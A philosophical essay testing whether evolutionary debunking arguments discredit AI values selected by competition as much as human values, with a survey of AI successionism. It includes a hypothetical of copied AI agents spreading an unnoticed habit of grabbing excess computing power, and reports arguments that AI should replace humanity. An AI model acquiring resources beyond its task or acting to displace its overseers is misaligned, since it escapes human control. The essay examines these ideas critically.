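# Does evolutionary debunking discredit AI values as much as human values?

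## Two sets of values and the charge that ours are an accident

Evolutionary debunking arguments in moral philosophy start from the claim that natural selection, which does not aim at moral truth, produced some human belief or value. The conclusion is that the belief or value has therefore lost its justification. Philosophers have mostly treated this as a problem for ethics in general, but the arguments also bear on a more practical dispute over whether people should mind if AI systems with different values one day take humanity's place.

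Suppose Anna thinks human morality is an accident of primate evolution. In her view, humans prize loyalty, fairness and the care of children because they descend from apes who lived in groups and raised helpless young. If a solitary, egg-laying animal had evolved a large brain instead, its moralists would now defend quite different values with equal confidence. So when people object that AI successors would not share human values, Anna replies that the successors' values have as good a claim to the future as ours, and that we think otherwise only because we are human.

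Ben asks Anna where the successors' values would come from. If many AI systems compete for customers, computing power and the chance to run in more copies, the survivors will be those whose goals helped them win. Those goals would be an accident of that contest, just as ours are an accident of primate history. So if Anna objects to human values because they are accidental, she should object equally to the successors' values.

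### How selection produces values

Three conditions are enough for natural selection to occur, according to a list that *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Members of a population differ in their traits (variation), offspring tend to resemble their parents in those traits (heredity), and some variants survive and reproduce more than others because of those traits (differential success).

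Suppose some mothers in a troop of monkeys guard their infants more closely than others do. If daughters take after their mothers and guarded infants survive more often, then after enough generations nearly every mother will guard her infants closely, and will presumably feel strongly about it. This happens because guarding infants leads to more monkeys who guard infants, whether or not guarding them is good.

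"Accident" is a loose word for this. Variants arise by chance, but chance does not determine which of them spread, and a species with helpless young was always likely to end up with devoted parents. Anna can fairly say that human values are contingent, meaning they could have been otherwise, but it does not follow that anyone is unjustified in holding them. Some values also look more contingent than others. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that an agent with almost any goal would have a use for physics, whereas art may come mostly from drives to signal to other people, and music looks like a by-product of how the human brain works. An AI without those drives might have no art.

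Lewontin's conditions do not require genes or bodies, so software could meet them. Suppose a company runs a thousand AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that differ slightly in their training or instructions. A copy of an agent has the same dispositions and skills as the original, and a modified version keeps most of them. The company periodically makes more copies of the agents that earn the most and deletes the others.

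Now suppose that one agent in a hundred has a habit of acquiring more computing power than its task needs, and that this habit gets it copied 10 per cent more often in each round. The ratio of agents with the habit to agents without it is multiplied by 1.1 every round. Starting from 1 to 99, the habit reaches half of the population after 49 rounds and 99 per cent of it after 97. That many generations of monkeys would take centuries, but a company might run the rounds in weeks, and the habit could spread without anyone there wanting it or even noticing it.

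Here, "selected AI values" means the goals and norms that AI agents would have because agents with them outcompeted other agents or were copied more often. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI development already works this way, with rival language models as the variants, successive model generations as the lineages and the market selecting among them. Boudry grants all three conditions but replies that people still decide which systems continue, much as dog breeders decide which dogs have puppies, and that breeders usually get friendly dogs. Ben's answer to Anna works only to the extent that the successors' values would come from competition rather than from somebody's design.

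### Values, moral beliefs and moral truth

Anna treats human "values" and human "morality" as the same thing, but the difference between them matters for her purposes. A value is something a person or other agent cares about and acts to promote. A moral belief is a judgement that something is right or wrong, good or bad. Loving your children is a value, while thinking that parents have a duty to love their children is a moral belief.

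The distinction goes back to David Hume. According to an Oxford University Press blog post (2015), his followers think that someone whose belief does not match the world should change the belief, while someone whose desire does not match the world may try to change the world. Similarly, a thermometer that reads 15 degrees in a 20-degree room is wrong, but a thermostat set to 15 in the same room is not. Followers of Immanuel Kant resist this sharp divide and think that reason can criticise aims as well as beliefs.

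Debunkers complain that natural selection is not truth-tracking, meaning it does not tend to produce true beliefs because they are true. This complaint makes sense when aimed at a moral belief, but it is harder to say what it means when aimed at a bare value, such as a wish, because a wish cannot be false.

Panickssery, who opposes AI succession, defends humanity from this position in *why i am not a successionist*. She concedes that a definition of moral value with a special place for biological humans "would be hard to justify". Her case rests on a preference for her own kind, "hardwired in me from biology", which she compares to preferring her own family, a preference she does not expect other families to share. Pointing out that evolution produced her preference is no objection, since she already says so. But one of her readers replied that humans also have a hardwired preference for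 hurting those who oppose them, which the reader works hard to sideline. An evolutionary origin neither justifies nor refutes a value, so Panickssery still has to explain why this inherited preference is one to act on.

Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs can be true and what would make them true. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. A realist who thinks cruelty is wrong thinks it would still be wrong even if every human and every AI came to enjoy it. On a stance-dependent view, moral truths depend on the attitudes of those who hold values, perhaps the attitudes they would have after long, well-informed reflection. Other philosophers deny that there are any moral truths.

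If realism is right, human moral beliefs can be false, and a history that had nothing to do with the truth gives some reason to suspect that they are. That history is much less of a problem on a stance-dependent view, where cruelty is wrong because of what human beings came to care about. But on such a view AI successors would have moral truths of their own, and Anna would need to explain to humans why they should act on moral truths that aren't theirs.

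Forethought, a research organisation, reaches a reassuring conclusion whether or not objective value exists. If it exists and our wishes conflict with it, on standard views we should follow objective value. If it doesn't exist, there is no such conflict, and AIs that reflect philosophically will produce an upgraded version of human values. That last claim assumes that the AIs start from something like human values, whereas AIs with selected values would start from whatever values had got them copied.

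### The successionists and their grounds

Anna has real counterparts, though few argue quite as she does. Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. In September 2025, people sympathetic to it met at the New York Academy of Sciences for a symposium on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take over from them. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised it, and the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence American AI policy. An earlier symposium under the same name drew about 100 people to a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's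 Future* (2025), which relays a report in Wired. Samuel could name only the keynote speakers, so most of the opinions from the New York event are anonymous.

Torres (2026) complains in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label hides the many technologists who reject AI successionism but still want "posthumans" to take over, provided that these are transformed human beings, such as people who have uploaded their minds to computers. AI successionists would accept new digital beings not descended from us. The difference matters to Anna and Ben because an uploaded human would at least start out with evolved human values.

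Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines "handoverism", a different view again, as the belief that humanity should hand control of its future to some all-powerful AI. Humans could live on under this arrangement. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people she met in San Francisco regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes available, and quotes an AI builder who did not prefer this outcome but could see no other option.

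Successionists proper give several grounds for their view, and Faggella's is consciousness. He told the New York audience that the capacity for experience may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, that humanity is a torch carrying this flame for now, and that AI might carry it much further and have kinds of experience that humans cannot imagine. He calls what should be carried onward "potentia". Shapiro, who used to believe the successionist case but no longer does, glosses the term as "the spark of life" in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026).

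Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement in 2022, appeals to cosmic progress. He thinks that the universe tends towards arrangements of matter that capture more energy, that intelligence is part of this tendency, and that people should help it along. He has written that his movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Even if the physics is right, it describes what the universe tends to do, and Verdon needs a further premise to reach a conclusion about what anyone should want. Elon Musk's October 2026 post, which called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", sounds similar. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres 2026) recounts that many readers took him to mean that AI should replace us, but the post does not go that far.

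Others appeal to kinship or fairness. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children". The computer scientist Richard Sutton has said that "we don't treat our children as machines that must be controlled". An AI researcher at the New York gathering told Samuel that he could accept human extinction because AIs had learned from human text, so the human spirit would in some sense survive. In 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page, who thought digital minds should take over, accused Musk of "speciesism" for disagreeing.

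The quotations from Moravec and Sutton appear in a catalogue by an opponent of their ideas, Kulveit (2025), whose *The Memetics of AI Successionism* is about why such ideas spread. He argues that people who build AI and know its dangers are under strain, and that a story in which replacing humanity is heroic relieves it. He does not offer this as a refutation, and he sketches arguments against the ideas themselves in an appendix. Even so, one reader objected that somebody could write much the same essay about the AI safety movement. Ben makes the same kind of objection to Anna, that an unflattering story about where a view came from counts for much less if the rival view has a similar one.

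None of these grounds requires the premise that human values are an accident of evolution, though the premise does surface in asides. Faggella warned his audience against questions that would "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes", and he has written on Twitter that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth. These remarks belittle one reason for not wanting AI successors, people's attachment to their own species, without giving a reason to want such successors. They are also awkward for Faggella, because his esteem for consciousness comes from the same chromosomes as other people's love of their children.

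The philosopher Eric Dietrich is the successionist who relies most on evolution, and his argument differs importantly from Anna's. In *Homo sapiens 2.0*, he begins from a duty to become morally better. He argues that humans can meet this duty only up to a point, since "our immorality arises because we evolved." Selection left us with strong preferences for our kin, our group and mating, and he traces child abuse, racism and rape to them. (Researchers dispute several of these explanations, especially the one for rape.) Machines, he thinks, could have sympathy without the drives that work against it. He concludes that we should build such machines and then bring about our own extinction.

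Dietrich thinks that evolution made humans bad, but not that it made their moral standards arbitrary. He measures people against a definite standard, which he calls the "Copernican turn", the realisation that other beings matter just as oneself does. If the evolved origin of human moral ideas discredited that standard, he would have no way to call the machines an improvement. His case also depends on the machines' history. They would be better than us mainly because they would "lack an evolutionary past like ours". That holds for machines that somebody carefully builds to be sympathetic. It is much less clear for machines that have come through a long competition with one another, which might have their own counterparts of the preferences he deplores.

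Ben's reply casts doubt on whether the successors would be free of the traits that competition breeds, as Dietrich supposes. Ben also argues, against Anna, that an origin in competition cannot count against one set of values without counting against the other. This is the parity argument, and it is a reconstruction, since no published author appears to state it in full.

If the evolutionary origin of human values removes our reason to prefer them, then an origin in competition among AI agents removes any reason to prefer the AI values it selects. Anyone who dismisses human values as an accident must therefore dismiss those AI values too. This leaves open whether human values survive the charge or both sets are discredited.

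## How evolutionary debunking works

Anna's remark that human morality is an accident of primate evolution is a claim about history, and true beliefs have histories too. To get from the origin of our moral beliefs to a verdict on them, she also needs a claim about how good natural selection is at producing true ones. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, combines the two claims in an argument that runs roughly like this:

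1. Causal premise: our evolutionary history explains why we have the moral beliefs we have.
2. Epistemic premise: evolution is not a truth-tracking process where moral truth is concerned.
3. Conclusion: none of our moral beliefs is justified.

The conclusion leaves open whether the beliefs are true. Someone who accepts the argument can infer only that nobody has good grounds for thinking cruelty wrong or for thinking it permissible. Kahane calls debunking arguments purely negative, because removing the justification for a belief does not justify its opposite. If Anna debunked the belief that humanity ought to continue, she would not have shown that humanity ought to make way for something else.

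### Undermining a belief without refuting it

Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone once slipped you a pill designed to make you believe that. You no longer have any reason to hold the belief, because the pill would have given it to you whether or not it was true. The discovery doesn't show that the belief is false, and one baobab species does in fact grow wild in north-west Australia. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt this case from one about Napoleon and Waterloo by the philosopher Richard Joyce.

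The discovery about the pill is an undercutting defeater, which removes your ground for a belief without showing the belief false. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, such as a botanist telling you that settlers had planted every baobab in Australia. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, illustrates undercutting with the example of learning that someone has doctored the evidence for a hypothesis, which removes your support for the hypothesis but doesn't count against it. Debunkers think that learning how morality evolved should affect our moral beliefs in the same way.

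If you learn about the pill, you can regain your justification by looking up baobabs in a book on Australian plants. It is much less obvious what you could look up to check that cruelty is wrong. In *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, Koon (2024) explicitly assumes that we cannot corroborate our moral beliefs with another faculty whose origins are free of similar doubts. He compares our moral sense to a scientific instrument that we have good reason to think is unreliable. We would not trust any of its readings until we had checked them against something else.

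Evolutionary debunking need not commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. Kahane gives the example of a theory that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation were due to a painful skin disease, which is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the theory is right, it would be absurd to reject the ideas because of it, since Marx gave reasons for them that we can assess without knowing anything about his skin. But if someone decides what to believe by flipping a coin, she has no other basis for the belief, and the coin flip has no connection with the truth. Once she notices this, she should give the belief up.

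So a belief's origin can discredit it if the process that produced it doesn't track the truth and nothing else supports the belief. This makes the causal premise quite demanding. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, yet his modest musical talent casts no doubt on relativity, because it left plenty of room for evidence to shape his theory. A debunker has to show that selection left no such room in ethics. It helps her case that people run out of moral reasons fairly quickly. Asked why pain is bad, most people can only say that it seems so, and if selection explains why it seems so, they have no further argument.

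### Darwin's bees

The worry is about as old as the theory of evolution. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that any social animal would acquire a conscience once its intellect was developed enough, but not necessarily one like ours. He wrote that if people were reared under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

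Mogensen recounts that this passage was badly received. An anonymous writer in *The Edinburgh Review* thought that society would fall apart if people came to believe that the sense of right and wrong resulted from "a series of accidents". Frances Cobbe, in *The Theological Review*, complained that Darwin had reduced conscience to a "provincial prejudice" of this little world.

Two worries are mixed up here. One is that moral truth doesn't affect what selection favours, so selection could favour killing brothers among bees as readily as guarding infants among monkeys. The other is that our morality is contingent, since we have the morality of apes rather than bees only because our ancestors were apes. Mogensen illustrates the second with whales' tails, which lie flat while fish tails stand upright. Flat tails are no better for swimming, and whales have them because they descend from land mammals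 that ran by flexing their spines up and down.

Most debunkers today rely on the claim that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs without regard to their truth. Mogensen thinks that their arguments fail and that we should instead be troubled by the contingency of our morality. If intelligent bees would reject our moral intuitions, and we have no special ground for trusting ours over theirs, then perhaps we should be less confident in ours. This argument works only if such disagreement should lower our confidence, and philosophers are divided about that. Anna, with her solitary egg-laying moralists, is closer to Darwin and Mogensen than to the best-known debunkers.

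### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street, the best known of those debunkers, argues against moral realism and, more broadly, against realism about every kind of value, including claims about what is good for a person or what she has reason to do. Realists hold that moral truths don't depend on our attitudes, so they have to explain how our attitudes came to match those truths.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, begins with the causal premise that evolution shaped our values. People nearly everywhere think that they have reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. She asks us to imagine creatures with the opposite values, who would run off cliffs because it would kill them and would attack their own young. They would soon die out. She adds that chimpanzees seem to feel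 some pull towards helping those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

Street thinks selection shaped "basic evaluative tendencies", such as whatever a bird feels that moves it to feed its chicks, rather than judgements such as "one ought to help those who help you". Our considered judgements developed much later from these tendencies, with help from culture and reflection. But if the tendencies had been very different, the judgements would have been too. If we had evolved more like lions, men would often feel that the situation called for killing another man's children, and the mothers would not resent them for long.

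The realist now has to say how these selective pressures are related to the independent moral truths. Suppose she says they aren't related. Then, Street says, letting selection shape our values was like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which could arrive only by luck. There are a vast number of possible moral codes, so it would be an astonishing coincidence if selection had pushed us towards the true one. The realist would have to conclude that most of our moral beliefs are probably mistaken, which Street finds far-fetched.

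The realist might answer that people have been reflecting on their values for thousands of years and could have corrected the influence of natural selection. Street agrees that reflection has changed our values a great deal, but she doesn't think it can bring them closer to independent truths. When we reflect on a moral judgement, we test it against the facts and our other moral judgements. If selection distorted all our moral judgements, we are testing distorted judgements against other distorted ones. Street's reply depends heavily on selection having distorted all of them. If even a few came from a better source, reflection could use those to test the rest.

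The realist could instead say that selection and moral truth are related because selection favoured ancestors who could grasp the moral truth. The philosopher Derek Parfit once suggested that, much as cheetahs were selected for speed, humans may have been selected for their ability to respond to reasons. Street calls this the tracking account and points out that, as a scientific hypothesis, it has to compete with other explanations of the same facts. Its rival is what she calls the adaptive link account, on which moral judgements spread because they got our ancestors to behave in ways that left more descendants. A reflex that pulls your hand off a hot stove links a situation to a useful response, and the judgement that you should help those who have helped you does the same in a more complicated way.

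Street gives three reasons for preferring the adaptive link account to the tracking account. First, it assumes less, because it can explain why parents think they should care for their children without appealing to independent moral truths. Second, it is clearer. Noticing a fire or a predator plainly helped animals survive, but detecting very low-frequency radio waves would not have helped most of them, and it is hard to see how an ancestor would have benefited from detecting a moral fact that could neither feed nor harm her. Third, it explains more. People have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, which makes sense if favouring one's group helped one's genes, but not if the tendency developed because outsiders really do matter less. The tracking account also doesn't help explain why nobody makes certain judgements, such as that an object's being purple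 is a reason to scream at it.

The point about clarity is strongest against realists who think that moral facts have no effects in the physical world. A realist who thought that moral facts were facts about, say, what keeps a group cooperating could quite easily explain why noticing them was adaptive. Street replies that this realist faces a similar problem, because she still holds that our attitudes don't determine which natural facts are the moral ones, and so she has to explain how creatures shaped by selection settled on the right ones.

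Street thinks that these are the only two options for a realist. Defenders of realism have since proposed third-factor replies, on which something else, such as the goodness of survival, explains both what selection favoured and what is true. Street concludes that we should keep our moral beliefs and drop realism. Her argument is conditional, since she calls her evolutionary story speculative and asks what would follow if it were roughly right.

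### Joyce's version

Joyce asks why we think in terms of right and wrong at all, whereas Street asks why we value the particular things we do. He argues that cooperation benefits people in the long run, but the temptation to cheat is immediate. Someone who thinks she is obliged to keep a bargain is more likely to resist that temptation than someone who merely wants to keep it. On his account, selection therefore favoured the capacity for moral judgement because it strengthened people's commitment to one another.

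In *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, Sinclair explains the argument by comparing moral beliefs with beliefs about boulders. Selection favoured ancestors who believed in boulders where there were boulders, so we can't explain how we came to have such beliefs without mentioning actual boulders. Joyce can explain moral beliefs without mentioning actual obligations, because believing in obligations would have kept our ancestors cooperating just as well even if there had been none. Joyce concludes from this that we have no grounds for our moral beliefs one way or the other.

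A capacity to make moral judgements doesn't determine which ones a person makes, so he also changes the pill. The new pill makes you form beliefs about Napoleon, but random triggers in your surroundings determine which ones. You should distrust those beliefs too.

Joyce, unlike Street, accepts the sceptical result, partly because he is a sceptic only about morality, whereas she thinks the argument would undermine all our other values too. He thinks moral talk purports to describe independent facts, and he suggests we might keep it as a useful fiction. He also argues that our moral judgements are probably false, but according to *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a lecture handout on his work, he needs further considerations to reach that conclusion.

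Sinclair doubts that a belief is unjustified just because we can explain it without mentioning its truth. We are justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, though tomorrow's sunrise plays no part in explaining why we believe it today. He also imagines judging that Jones's act of torture is wrong, partly because it causes agony that the victim doesn't want. We can explain this judgement by citing only the agony and an evolved capacity for moral judgement. But if the agony is what makes the torture wrong, then he is responding to what matters, and he would not have made the judgement if the act had been harmless.

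I think Sinclair is right about the simple principle, but the debunker has a better one available.

Koon holds that a belief loses its justification when the balance of independent evidence suggests that whatever produced it is unreliable. This principle undermines the belief in the pill case but not the one in the sunrise case. It also rules out Sinclair's reply about Jones, because that reply assumes that unwanted agony makes an act wrong, and the reliability of such beliefs is in question. Sinclair admits that the assumption is unsettling but thinks it fair, because the burden of proof is on the debunker. Whether either side may rely on its own moral beliefs here is a separate dispute, as is whether debunking would also undermine our beliefs about what counts as good evidence.

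### All moral beliefs, or only some

Joyce and Street offer global debunking arguments, which target every belief in a large domain, such as morality. Local debunking arguments target only some beliefs in a domain, often to support a rival moral theory.

The best known local argument concerns a runaway trolley. Many people would divert it so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone in front of it to save the five. The psychologist Joshua Greene suggests that our ancestors evolved a strong aversion to close-up violence because it was around for a very long time, but had no chance to evolve one to killing at a distance with machinery. The philosopher Peter Singer concludes that the difference between pushing and diverting has no moral importance, and both take this to favour utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall.

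Kahane doubts that debunkers can discredit only some moral beliefs. Greene thinks it an accident of evolution that we care so little about distant strangers, and infers that we should care about them more. But evolution equally explains why we care about people nearby, so one could just as well infer that we needn't care about anyone. Egoism is open to the same objection, since selection obviously favours looking after oneself. Debunkers who want to keep some moral beliefs therefore have to show that those beliefs have a better origin than the ones they attack.

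### How much of morality did selection produce?

The discussion so far has assumed the causal premise, which is open to serious doubt. Arnon and Yair Levy argue in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* that most scientists who study the question think culture shaped the content of moral norms far more than biology did. Attitudes to slavery, the position of women and gay rights have changed enormously within a few centuries, much too fast for genetic evolution to be the cause.

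They also suspect Street of choosing convenient examples. Many people believe that racism is deplorable or that we should avoid eating meat, and it is hard to see how either belief would have helped anyone's ancestors reproduce. A belief that contraception is wrong or that men may kill their stepchildren might well have helped, yet neither is close to universal. Nearly every society has some rule against harming people, but societies differ greatly over whom one may harm and when.

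The biology is less tidy than Street's list of judgements suggests. She explains our concern for family by kin selection, the theory that genes for helping relatives can spread because relatives tend to share them. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when rB − C > 0, where C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number the relative gains, and r is how closely related they are. For full siblings r is one half, so selection favours giving up one expected child only if your full sister gains more than two. Otherwise the rule predicts that you will not help her, and it often predicts conflict between parents and their young. These models also predict behaviour, and they don't directly explain what we believe.

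Joyce's account has its own difficulties. Isserow (2019), in *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, argues that emotions such as guilt, which are much older than moral concepts, could already have made our ancestors keep their bargains. Joyce also thinks that moral judgement requires language. But language probably needed a good deal of cooperation to develop, so people may have cooperated well before they had moral judgements to help them.

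William FitzPatrick, who revised the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* in 2025, observes that if someone believes there is a prime number between 5,000 and 10,000, we explain her belief by the proof that convinced her and don't look for an evolutionary cause. He thinks some moral beliefs also come from reasoning. A person who learns that she has an evolved bias towards her own group can decide that the bias is unwarranted and adopt a more egalitarian view. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that most moral reasoning is an attempt to justify gut feelings after the fact, but even he accepts that people sometimes reason their way to a moral judgement.

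Street would ask what the egalitarian was relying on when she decided that her bias was unwarranted, and would expect the answer to be another evolved attitude, such as sympathy. Much of the disagreement is about whether moral reasoning has standards of its own, as mathematics does. If it does, it can correct the attitudes we inherited. If it only uses some inherited attitudes to revise others, it can make them more consistent without making them more likely to be true.

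Debunkers can reply that their argument doesn't require selection to fully explain our values. Dale and Saad's causal premise is only that selection "significantly shaped" our values, and Koon's is that our moral instincts were selected principally for something other than true belief. Similarly, a thermometer in direct sunlight is unreliable even though it also responds to the air temperature. Debunkers also don't need to know exactly which evolutionary story is right. Kahane notes that if some of our moral dispositions spread by chance rather than selection, that would make matters worse, since chance doesn't track the truth either.

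This reply justifies some loss of confidence in our moral beliefs, but it doesn't obviously show that none of them are justified. If you know roughly how much the sun adds to a thermometer reading, you can subtract it. Kahane argues that we can often tell which beliefs selection influenced most. If so, we should lower our confidence in each belief in proportion to that influence. To show that no moral belief is justified, the debunker also has to show that the other influences, culture and reflection, are no better at tracking moral truth than selection was.

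Levy and Levy think this would be hard to show, because people who learn from one another pay some attention to consistency and evidence, and they cite how well this has worked in science and technology. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, because a society with bad morals may prosper for centuries, while a bridge built on bad engineering falls down. Mogensen thinks the evidence favours the view that moral norms spread partly because groups that had them outcompeted other groups. If so, much cultural change was selection too, and it too worked regardless of whether the winning norms were right.

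Isserow thinks that gaps in the evidence currently prevent us from telling whether the true history of our moral faculties would debunk them, and that this uncertainty may itself be a reason for doubt. We would then be like someone who finds an empty packet by the bed and can't tell whether it held belief pills or aspirin.

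## The parity argument, premise by premise

Anna can now state her case more carefully. Natural selection shaped human values without regard to moral truth, and nothing else vouches for them, so people have no good ground for insisting on them when AI successors turn up with different ones. Ben accepts her principle about origins for the sake of argument and adds a claim about the successors:

1. If selection for something other than moral truth shaped a set of values, those values lose their justification unless there is independent reason to trust them.
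2. Selection for something other than moral truth shaped human values.
3. Selection for something other than moral truth would also shape selected AI values.
4. So human values and selected AI values both lose their justification, unless there is independent reason to trust them.
5. So the evolutionary origin of human values is no reason to defer to selected AI values.

Step 5 is the modest conclusion. The five steps don't establish the stronger levelling conclusion, that neither set of values is preferable to the other.

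Anna holds premises 1 and 2. Ben can doubt both, because he only wants to show her what follows from her view once she accepts premise 3. "Values" here must include moral beliefs, such as the belief that parents should care for their children, because a mere wish doesn't have the kind of justification that debunking could remove.

### The premises

Premise 1 applies only to values that spread because they served some other purpose, and it exempts values that we have independent reason to trust. It is therefore narrower than the idea that a belief is suspect if its history could have gone differently. People often say that someone believes a thing only because she is a liberal, a Christian or an American. Vavova argues in *Irrelevant Influences* that evidence of such influences undermines a belief only in some cases.

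To see how the exception works, suppose a company keeps whichever translation agents earn the most money. This is a poor way to find accurate translators, because customers who can't read the original may pay for fluent nonsense. But if someone who knows both languages checks the surviving agents and finds them accurate, it no longer matters how the company chose them. In ethics, it is much harder to say who could do the checking.

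Premise 2 is the causal premise of the ordinary debunking argument, and it is open to the same doubts. One of them, which *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* also raises, is that people may hold some moral beliefs because they recognise good reasons for them. This objection is a problem for Anna, because if it succeeds, human values have a better origin than she supposed.

Premise 3 is partly true by definition, since only values that spread through competition or copying count as selected AI values. It still needs evidence that the competition would reward something other than moral truth, and that real successors would have values of this kind. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, thinks that today's language models have no goals of their own and absorb human values from the text they learn from. If successors were like that, Ben's argument would not apply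 to them.

### Why the modest conclusion follows

Street compared natural selection to wind and tides pushing a boat meant to reach Bermuda. If Anna wakes up to find that her boat has drifted all night, she has good reason to doubt that Bermuda lies ahead. If a nearby captain had steered by compass, she would have good reason to change boats. But if the only other boat in sight has also drifted all night, on different currents, her own boat's drift gives her no reason to board it.

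Kahane observes that debunking a belief can at most raise the relative justification of its opposite, and that there may be debunking explanations for both sides of a dispute. Premises 1 and 2 alone would therefore leave human values less justified than any rival with a better origin. According to premise 3, selected AI values do not have a better origin.

Ben can reach the modest conclusion, that the origin of human values is no reason to defer to selected AI values, even if one of Anna's premises is false. If premise 1 or premise 2 is false, the debunking argument fails, and the origin of human values gives her no reason to abandon them. If both are true, premise 3 implies that the argument debunks the AI values too. So Anna has to attack premise 3 or find some independent reason to trust the AI values. Such a reason would support deferring to them without her remarks about primates.

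This holds only for complaints that remove justification. It doesn't answer Dietrich's complaint that evolution made people behave badly. Ben can answer that only by predicting how competition would make machines behave.

The argument is also harder to defend if justification comes in degrees, as Kahane suggests in saying that evolutionary influence should lower our confidence in proportion to its strength. Suppose selection accounts for most of what humans value, but competition has only slightly altered a set of AI values that careful people designed. Anna could then say that both sets of values have lost some justification, but human values have lost more. To block this, Ben needs to strengthen premise 3 to claim that selection would distort selected AI values at least as much as it has distorted ours. If it would distort them more, human values would keep more of their justification.

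### Levelling the two sets of values

Some people will hear Ben's reply and decide that it makes no difference whose values shape the future. To get there they need a further premise:

6. Nothing but the debunked justification could favour either set of values.

Suppose two families claim the same house, and a court finds that both their deeds are forged. One family could still have the better claim, for instance if it has lived there for forty years. The judge has to consider any other relevant facts, and she can treat the two claims as equal only if there are none.

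Human beings may have something that corresponds to the forty years. Panickssery prefers her own kind as she prefers her own family, and she doesn't base this on any claim that human values are truer. On a stance-dependent view, what people care about may settle what they have reason to do, wherever their concerns came from. Or the AI successors might have something in their favour, such as happier lives. Each suggestion is disputable, but the levelling conclusion requires rejecting all of them, and the parity argument doesn't help with that.

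Kahane distinguishes three claims: that none of our evaluative beliefs is justified as things stand, that none can be justified, and that we cannot justify any evaluative proposition at all. If a debunker establishes only the first, her scepticism may be short-lived, because someone could find a better argument for some of the old beliefs. Step 4 makes the first claim, with an exception for independent reasons, but premise 6 needs something closer to the third.

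Even with premise 6, the levelling conclusion is ambiguous. It follows if it means that we have no grounds for preferring either set of values, but not if it means that the two sets are equally good, just as discovering that two restaurant reviews are fake doesn't show that the restaurants are equally good. "Neither is better" is also an evaluative belief, so someone who thinks that debunking has removed the justification for every evaluative belief has to accept that this one is unjustified too. Kahane notes that on the bleakest version of the global argument we couldn't justifiably believe that we have reason to do anything, and this would include stepping aside for a machine.

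### Dismissing AI values as "whatever won"

Ben has to apply the argument to his own values too. Suppose he says nobody should care what the successors value, since their values are merely whatever won a contest for computing power. Anna can reply that human values are merely whatever won a contest for food and mates. If winning a contest discredits the winner's values, it discredits both sets. If it doesn't, Ben has given no reason to look down on the AI's values.

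Defenders of humanity can easily slip into this. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks imagines AIs that can rewrite their own code and therefore their own values. He fears they might converge on maximising their fitness, so that evolution "overcomes all other sources of moral worth" and the AIs spread and displace whatever is in their way. If the complaint is that such values would exist only because they spread, it applies to people too. But Hendrycks also says these AIs would be antithetical to human flourishing. The parity argument doesn't apply to that objection, which is about what the AIs would do. His objection does rely on a human view of what flourishing is worth, which raises the question of whether anyone may use their own values to judge the dispute.

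Other defenders of humanity have already given up the claim that our values have a better origin. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill us all, has a page called *Human Values Are Contingent*. One heading describes kindness as a "glorious accident". The page's guess is that people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe because our ancestors needed to predict one another, and the handiest model of another hominid's brain was their own. People who accept that kindness is accidental can't object to an AI's values on the grounds that they are accidental. They have to object to what the AI would value, or say that they love what they love and don't need their values to have a respectable origin.

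Kahane describes the same trap in a dispute between moral philosophers. Singer suggests that two thousand years of Christian influence on our society may explain our views on abortion, suicide and euthanasia. But Nietzsche, who also blamed Christianity for distorting Western morality, would have seen Singer's own utilitarianism as a residue of it. Kahane advises anyone who supports her own belief by citing a distorting influence on an opponent's to at least make sure that nothing similar shaped hers. Anna fails this test if she prefers selected AI values because human values evolved, and Ben fails it if he prefers human values because the AI's were selected.

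### Agents without moral beliefs

Street compares evaluative judgements to reflexes and to the snap of a Venus flytrap, but she says there is a radical difference, because a judgement is a conscious state that its owner can reflect on and revise. A flytrap closes on insects because flytraps that did so left more descendants, but it can't be debunked, since it has no beliefs for that history to undermine.

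Some selected AI agents might be like flytraps in this respect. For example, an agent might acquire more computing power than it needs because this habit got its predecessors copied. If it has that goal but no view about whether the goal is good, its values have no justification to lose, so step 4 isn't true of it and, strictly speaking, the parity argument doesn't apply.

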